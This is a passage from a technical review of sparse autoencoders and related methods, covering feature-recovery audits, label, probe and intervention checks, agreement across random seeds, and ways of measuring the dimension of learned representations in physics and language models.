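TopK reconstructed inputs better than L1 at similar sparsity, but it recovered clearly more features only at about four active components. At eight or more, both methods recovered about the same small number. Within each method, the settings with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. An average input contains only about one of the 22 features, so every setting in the table allows too many active components. The setting closest to that number recovered the most features, and Bal did not test any lower.

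Bal then adds two interventions to the audit. For *ablation*, Bal presents a feature on its own, sets the matching component to zero, and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. For *steering*, Bal switches the component on while the feature is absent and checks whether the feature's output rises.

The median ablation ratio was 169 with k = 4. It was exactly zero with k = 13 because, for 17 of the 22 features, the best-matching component was never active when the feature was present. In the abstract, Bal describes this as up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar. That claim is too strong because the 17 include matches of any quality, and Bal names only one that passed the bar, at 0.92.

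A second run, with all sources of randomness fixed, gives a fairer estimate. With k = 4, all 22 features passed the bar, and two of them (9%) had a component that never responded. With k = 13, 18 features passed, and three of those (17%) had such a component. The share recovered at k = 13 was 11% in the earlier run and 82% in this one, which shows how much single runs can differ.

All five failures in the second run have the same cause. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, which works well if the two are rarely present together. The autoencoder learned one column for each pair. Component 78, for example, was active whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, which points the other way, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine, so the component counts as a match for both features. With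 a signed score, like the one Korznikov and colleagues use, none of the five would have counted as matches. The gap between geometry and effect in this run is therefore partly due to the scoring, which is easy to fix.

Steering the same components gave a different result. When Bal pushed component 78 to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other features' outputs changed. So a successful steering experiment does not show that the component detects the feature.

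Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of example sentences. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven components never responded to its concept. The median ablation ratio was 1.6, so removing a component affected its matched concept only slightly more than unrelated concepts. One component was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The study is a single-author preprint with small samples, and its concept directions are estimates, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for other models.

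### What stands in for a known quantity in a language model

For the particles, researchers can check a component by fitting it to the true force. They have no list of true features for a language model, so they use labels, probes and interventions instead.

The most common check is to have another language model label a component, then test how well the label matches the component's values. In the procedure described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), the labelling model is given texts on which the component has a high value and texts on which it has a low one, and it proposes a concept that distinguishes them. A language model then marks which new texts contain that concept, and the score is the agreement between its marks and the component's values. A high score means that someone can describe when the component is active, but not that the model being studied uses that concept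 as a unit. A mixture of features that often occur together could also get a sensible label.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept. Probing is closer to the force test, but it covers only concepts that someone thought to label. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation with 113 probing tasks, in which classifiers trained on autoencoder components did no better than those trained on the raw representation. They point out that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. Probes can therefore show that information is present without showing that the autoencoder divided it up correctly.

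Of the three checks, only interventions test how a component affects the model's output. In a study by He and colleagues, for instance, the researchers looked for components that are active during refusals and used them to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. Answers counted as refusals if they contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that only apologised more would also score well. In the comparisons that Peng and colleagues review, prompting and fine-tuning both steered language models better than autoencoders did. A component that mixes related features may still push the output in the intended direction.

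Peng and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are a poor choice for acting on concepts we can already name but a good one for finding concepts we had not thought of, such as qualities that make people click on a headline. This defence of sparse autoencoders is reasonable, because when a component suggests a hypothesis, a researcher can test it on new data without assuming that the component is one of the model's true features.

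Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the usual checks can establish by handicapping the autoencoder. In one version they froze the decoder columns at random directions, in another they froze the encoder, and in a third they let the columns move only as long as their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. They report these results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

| Check | Handicapped autoencoders | Fully trained |
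|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

So an autoencoder can pass all of these checks without having been free to learn its directions. Some of the third version's success may still come from real learning, however. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, which is far more agreement than chance would give in a representation with over 2,000 components. The comparison still shows that a label score of 0.90 means little until we know the score of a version whose learning was restricted.

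### Components and vortices in a fluid simulation

Components are easier to check in networks that simulate physics, because the simulator supplies known quantities to compare them with. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a graph network that predicts fluid flow around a cylinder and represents each mesh point with 128 numbers. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty to rewrite these numbers as 1,024 components, then compared the components' activity with *vorticity*, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates at each point.

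Hu and Liu selected the most important components, added up their values at each point, and checked what percentage of the most active points were among the 10% with the highest vorticity. The figure was 70% when they selected components by variance. Choosing the points where the original 128 numbers form the longest vector gave 64%, principal component analysis gave 57%, and choosing points at random gave 10%. They write that every version of their method beat the alternatives, but the version that selected components by entropy only equalled the 64% from vector length.

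Most of the agreement with vorticity was thus already visible in the length of the original representation. The test also pools many components, so it cannot show whether any one of them represents a vortex. Maps of three individual components show activity in different parts of the flow, but no score accompanies them. Since the simulator provides vorticity at every point, a researcher could fit each component to it and report R², as Cranmer and colleagues did for forces. The researcher could then change the component and check whether the predicted flow changes accordingly.

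### Agreement between random seeds

If an autoencoder finds features that really exist in a network, a second one trained from different random weights should find them too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 components. They counted a component as reappearing in another run if that run had a column whose cosine with the component's own column was at least 0.7. On average, components reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

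Removing a set of stable components damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable components were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their automatic labels were more likely to describe fragments of words.

The unstable components are not just noise, because together they spanned a similar space from run to run. The individual columns, which are the axes within that space, differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect by planting features confined to a few dimensions. The autoencoders recovered the space but not the separate features.

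Autoencoders trained from different seeds tend to agree less as they get larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches between two seeds for 92% of components in an autoencoder with 512 components, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the largest also had twice as many active components per input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an autoencoder with only 15 components. For networks trained to solve differential equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) found an average cosine of only about 0.35 between the matched columns of different runs.

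Changes to training can raise the agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports an improvement for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, but warns that the gains claimed for an earlier method came from giving the runs the same starting weights. Even when the starting weights differ, agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a planted feature. When the number of active components is too low, the loss favours mixtures of features that occur together, so autoencoders with different seeds could all learn the same wrong directions.

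## What the number of surviving components says about dimension

Suppose an L1 penalty leaves two of a network's 100 components in use. Whether the network has learned a two-dimensional representation depends on how we measure dimension. Researchers use several measures, which can give different values for the same representation.

### Four measures on twelve points

Suppose a representation has four components, and the last two are always zero. The first two are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The dataset has twelve such points, at angles of 0°, 10°, 40°, 90°, 100°, 130°, 180°, 190°, 220°, 270°, 280° and 310°.

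The *count of surviving components* is the number of components whose standard deviation exceeds a cut-off. Here the first two components have a standard deviation of 0.71 and the others have a standard deviation of 0, so the count is two for any cut-off between 0 and 0.71.

The second measure is the number of principal components needed to reach 95% of the total variance. The twelve points have a variance of 0.5 along every direction in the plane, so the first component accounts for only half the total and the count is again two.

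The *participation ratio* uses the same variances v but needs no cut-off:

(sum of v)² / (sum of v²)

For the twelve points this is (0.5 + 0.5)² / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Unequal variances give a smaller, usually fractional value, such as 1.6 for variances of 3 and 1. The effective dimension used earlier for vectors on a sphere has the same form, but it uses the absolute values in one vector instead of variances over a dataset.

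The *intrinsic dimension* of the circle is 1, because one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. We can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a set of dimension d, the number within a small distance r of any one of them grows as rᵈ. The chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than m times as far away as its nearest is then 1/mᵈ, and it follows that

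average of ln(distance to second-nearest / distance to nearest) = 1/d

The point at 0° has its nearest neighbour at 10°, a distance of 0.17, and its second-nearest at 40°, a distance of 0.68. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.37. For the points at 10° and 40° it is 1.09 and 0.28, and the other nine points repeat these three values. The average is 0.91, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.91, or about 1.1.

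A real estimate needs far more than twelve points and can still be wrong. If the points were evenly spaced, each would have two equally close neighbours, so all the logarithms would be zero and the estimate would be infinite. Noise is a more common problem. If the noise in all four components is larger than the distance between neighbouring points, each neighbourhood looks four-dimensional and the estimate rises towards 4, even though the circle is still visible at a larger scale.

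Two changes to the circle show what each measure depends on:

| Representation | Surviving components | Directions for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in two of the four components | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Same circle spread over all four components | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Circle flattened to a fifth of its height | 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.0 |

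The second row replaces (x, y, 0, 0) with ½(x + y, x − y, x + y, x − y), which keeps every distance the same. Only the count of surviving components changes, because it is the only one of the four measures that depends on the axes, so it means little without a penalty. An L1 penalty would favour the first version, whose average L1 norm is 1.19, over the second, whose average is 1.83.

A variable with low variance can still be important. In the third row, the first direction accounts for 96% of the variance, so the 95% rule discards the second. But without the second direction, we could not tell the upper half of the flattened circle from the lower half.

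### Why a curved set can need extra components

A single continuous component cannot represent position on a circle, because it must return to its starting value after a full turn and so takes the same value at two or more different points. The angle is not continuous, since it jumps from 360° to 0°. Two surviving components can therefore mean either a two-dimensional region or a one-dimensional closed curve.

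The forces in the planar particle simulations vary in both strength and direction, so their intrinsic dimension is 2, which matches the two message components. If every force had the same strength, the intrinsic dimension would be 1, but the messages would still need two components for the node function to recover the net force from their sum.

Embedding theory limits how many extra components a curved set can require. Frank and colleagues use it to work out how many measurements determine the state of a chaotic system. A component is much like a measurement of where a point lies on the set. For a set of dimension d, d measurements can be enough to distinguish a point from its close neighbours, but distant parts of the set may still give the same measurements. Two curves in a plane can cross, and a small change to either one moves the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions, a small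 change is enough to separate them. In general, two d-dimensional pieces in a space of m dimensions cross in a set of dimension 2d − m, so they generally do not cross once m reaches 2d + 1.

A smooth set of intrinsic dimension d needs at least d components and at most 2d + 1. If a network kept the fewest components that can represent the set, eight surviving components would mean an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 8. But a penalty may leave more components than necessary, so only the upper limit of 8 holds, provided the discarded components carry no information.

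In simulations where Frank and colleagues started the search far from the true state, they often found incorrect states that fitted a handful of measurements almost perfectly. An accurate fit to a few measurements therefore does not show that those measurements are enough to identify the state.

### Counting the ways a mechanical system can move

Testing how well these measures work on trained networks requires systems whose dimension is known independently. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one such test using an L1-type penalty in *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems*. Their model, SPS-GAN, generates trajectories or videos of moving objects and trains against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones.

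The latent state consists of ten positions q and ten momenta p, far more than the systems require. A learned energy function H determines how they change. Without friction or external forces, the equations are

rate of change of qᵢ = ∂H/∂pᵢ

rate of change of pᵢ = −∂H/∂qᵢ

The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of ∂H/∂qᵢ. It favors an energy H that does not depend on the unnecessary positions.

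This differs from an L1 penalty on the positions themselves. A freely moving particle's position keeps changing even though its energy does not depend on position, so a component with zero slope can still change. Yang and colleagues therefore generated 4,096 trajectories and counted the principal directions needed for 95% of the variance in the latent positions, rather than counting zeros.

They compared the result with the system's *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe its configuration. A pendulum has one, its angle, and a double pendulum has two. The count matched the expected value in all 11 settings, which were seven simulated systems, two sets of real trajectories and two sets of real videos. The expected value was one in seven settings and two in the other four, so these tests provide little evidence about systems with more degrees of freedom.

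The penalty strength mattered a great deal:

| Penalty strength λ | Mass on a spring | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Two bodies | Three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.03, 0.05 or 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the model spread the motion of a single pendulum over five directions. At λ = 0.01 it still used two, with an error only slightly higher than at λ = 0.03 (0.00047 against 0.00043). A researcher looking only at accuracy could easily have chosen the weaker penalty and counted one dimension too many.

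Yang and colleagues tested no penalty strength above 0.10, so the table does not show what happens when the penalty is too strong. A strong penalty can remove a real variable that improves prediction only a little, as the second coordinate of the flattened circle might. It can also merge two processes into one latent variable, as it did in the networks trained on rats' choices.

The match also depended on the 95% cut-off. For the double-pendulum videos, the first two directions accounted for 95.1% of the variance, just over the cut-off. Yang and colleagues varied the cut-off in seven of the settings, with three training runs each. At 90% and 95% every run gave the expected count, but at 99% only the runs for the three-body system did. The largest relative drop in variance from one direction to the next is better evidence for their result, because it requires no cut-off and came at the expected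 place in all 11 settings. When they set the directions after that drop to zero while generating trajectories in the five frictionless simulations, the error hardly changed.

The expected values are open to question. Describing two bodies orbiting each other requires the distance between them and the angle of the line joining them. Yang and colleagues reduce this to one degree of freedom because angular momentum is conserved, so they can solve for the distance without knowing the angle. For three bodies, which they assume stay in an equilateral triangle, they count two degrees of freedom, the triangle's size and its rotation. But their equations for the triangle have the same form as those for two bodies, and angular momentum is conserved there too. A consistent rule would give both systems one degree of freedom or both two, and either way one of the 11 matches would become a mismatch.

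The latent state must also encode the angle of the two bodies, because the model cannot draw their positions without it. The angle may be in the momenta, which the count does not include.

### One pendulum with several dimensions

Other researchers can correctly say that a pendulum has two dimensions because they include momentum, which the count here leaves out. Predicting a pendulum's motion requires both its angle and its angular velocity, which together form its *phase space*. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, tried to recover this space from videos of a real pendulum.

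Their network turns a short window of video frames into a few latent variables and learns to predict the latent variables of the next window. It does not reconstruct the images. The loss rewards *mutual information*, a measure of how much the latent variables for one window reveal about those for the next. It also includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but they gave the prediction term a weight of 100, so the penalty has little influence and the main constraint is the size of the bottleneck.

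The mutual information rose as latent variables were added, up to two, and then levelled off. This alone would not be conclusive, because the estimator cannot give more than about 10 bits, and reaching that limit could also make the curve level off. But the errors in reading the angle and the angular velocity from the latent variables also dropped sharply at two and then stayed flat.

They then trained networks with eight latent variables and estimated the dimension afterwards. TwoNN, which uses the ratio of distances described above, and another nearest-neighbour method that uses more neighbours both gave about 2. The participation ratio, which they computed from the covariance between successive windows rather than the variances within one, was slightly higher. They attribute this to the curvature of the set. The first two principal directions accounted for only about 90% of the variance,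 so the 95% rule would have given at least three.

| What they counted or estimated | Result for the pendulum |
|---|---|
| Latent variables available | 8 |
| Principal directions needed for 95% of variance | at least 3 |
| Participation ratio | slightly above 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimates | about 2 |
| Variables in the phase space | 2 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates are the most convincing here because the angle is periodic, so the phase space is a cylinder. A cylinder is usually drawn in three dimensions, but it can be flattened into a ring, with the angle running around it and the angular velocity increasing outwards. The networks with two latent variables learned such a ring. Those with eight had room for a more curved version, which spans more principal directions but takes no more variables to describe.

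The larger latent space also made training more reliable. With two latent variables, a simple readout of the angle had an average error of 16° over ten runs, although the best run was off by only 1.6°. With eight, the average error was 0.2°. A bottleneck of the right size can therefore fail because training went badly, and a researcher who trained only one network of each size might reject the correct dimension. Martini and colleagues avoided this in their sweep by training at least ten networks per setting and reporting the one with the highest mutual information on test data.

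### Dimension depends on the data and the task

Martini and colleagues also varied the number of video frames in each window. With a single frame, the network could represent the angle but not the angular velocity, because a still image does not show how fast the pendulum is moving. The pendulum has two variables regardless of the window length, but the representation can only include those that can be inferred from the input.

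In *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) studied a case where the choice of data determines the dimension. They used the Fermi–Hubbard model, in which electrons hop along a row of L sites and two electrons repel each other when they share a site. Each site also has its own potential, an energy that makes it more or less attractive to electrons. For many random sets of potentials, they computed the *ground state*, the state with the lowest energy, and described it by three numbers per site.

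They trained ordinary autoencoders, without a sparsity penalty, to compress these 3L numbers. The loss included terms that kept the latent space bounded, smooth and evenly filled, but only the bottleneck fixed the number of latent variables. They tried bottleneck sizes from L − 3 to L + 2 for every even L from 4 to 14. For each L, the test error dropped sharply at L − 1 latent variables and then levelled off, so the 18 numbers for six sites could be compressed to five.

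The number L − 1 also follows from the physics. There are L potentials, but because the number of electrons is fixed, adding the same constant to all of them shifts the energy of every state equally and leaves the ground state unchanged. Only L − 1 of the potentials' degrees of freedom therefore affect the ground state. This makes the test particularly clear, because there are six different known answers, ranging from 3 to 13.

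The number of latent variables matches the intrinsic dimension here because the ground states form something like a solid ball with L − 1 dimensions, which has no loops that would require extra components.

Spare latent variables did not worsen reconstruction, but they made it harder to find the ground states of new potentials. Frohnert and colleagues searched for these states with the trained decoder, adjusting the latent variables to minimize the energy. The error was smallest with L − 1 variables and rose again with more, because the search could then move in directions that do not correspond to real quantum states. Testing a representation on a second task like this can reveal spare components that the reconstruction error does not.

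The dimension L − 1 is specific to this collection of Fermi–Hubbard ground states. Frohnert and colleagues kept the strength of the repulsion between electrons fixed, and they expect that varying it would add one more dimension. If they had used the same potential on every site, the ground state would never have changed and the dimension would have been zero.

The number of surviving components depends on the task as well as the data. In the particle simulations, messages that carry planar forces need two components, but one is enough for the version that predicts energies. Each number is how many values must pass from one particle to another for that prediction, not the dimension of the particles' state, which includes every position and velocity. Similarly, the single component left in the dark matter network does not mean that the halos have only one relevant property.

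### Chaotic patterns without an exact answer

Frank and colleagues estimated 8, 18 and 28 dimensions for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with patterns of length 22, 44 and 66, respectively. They used the autoencoder described earlier, whose extra linear layers and weight decay limit the number of directions without an L1 penalty. They described each pattern by its height at 64 or 72 points and took the dimension from the drop in the singular values of the latent data.

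The comparison is less direct than for the ground states, because no simple argument gives the correct number. The estimates agree with mathematical analyses, with counts of the physical modes that remain active, and with earlier autoencoders. Agreement with the earlier autoencoders is the least useful evidence, since similar autoencoders could share the same error.

The numbers also estimate the dimension of the *inertial manifold*, a smooth set that every solution quickly approaches and then never leaves. The long-run patterns form the *attractor*, which lies inside the manifold and may have a lower dimension. An estimate of 8 is therefore an upper limit on the attractor's dimension, which Frank and colleagues say is often too hard to compute.

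The number of surviving singular values is the number of linear directions the latent data spans, so it would be 2 for a circle, even though a circle is one-dimensional. A nonlinear encoder can flatten many curved sets before the singular values are computed, but not one that closes on itself. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension of the same latent data would be a useful check, although such estimates need many more points as the dimension grows.

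### Active components are not dimensions

All these measures describe a whole dataset. Sparse autoencoders have another measure, the average number of components active for each input. This average can be higher or lower than the dimension of the model's representation.

We can see this by building sparse autoencoders for the circle by hand. Their components cannot be negative, so we place decoder columns at regular intervals all the way around and rebuild each point from the nearest one or two:

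| Decoder columns | Active per input | Used over the whole dataset | Participation ratio of the data | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, at 90° intervals | up to 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12, at 30° intervals | up to 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 360, at 1° intervals | 1, with an error below 1% | 360 | 2 | 1 |

The table's last two columns never change, because the circle is the same each time. The number of components in use depends on how many columns we provide, and the number active per input depends on that number and on how much error we accept.

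The researcher also largely sets the number of components active per input, directly in a TopK autoencoder and through λ with an L1 penalty. Bal's autoencoders in the previous section all rewrote the same small network's eight-number representation, yet the average number of active components ranged from 4.0 to 14.7. The dimension of that representation is at most eight by any of the four measures, and it was the same for every autoencoder.

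If the reconstruction were exact, the number of active components per input would be an upper limit on intrinsic dimension. An input rebuilt from at most k columns lies in a flat piece of at most k dimensions, and a collection of such pieces also has intrinsic dimension of at most k, however many there are. But autoencoders trained on language models leave part of the variance unexplained, and that part may contain further dimensions. Even with exact reconstruction, the limit would apply to each piece separately, and the pieces together could span more than k directions.

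For example, Lu and colleagues made artificial data from three four-dimensional subspaces. The data have an intrinsic dimension of 4 but span 12 directions. Their TopK autoencoder's active count equalled the intrinsic dimension only because they had set k to 4.

To measure the dimension of a language model's representation, a researcher should therefore apply principal component analysis, the participation ratio or a nearest-neighbour estimate to the representation itself. None of these gives the number of features, which can exceed the number of components under the superposition hypothesis.
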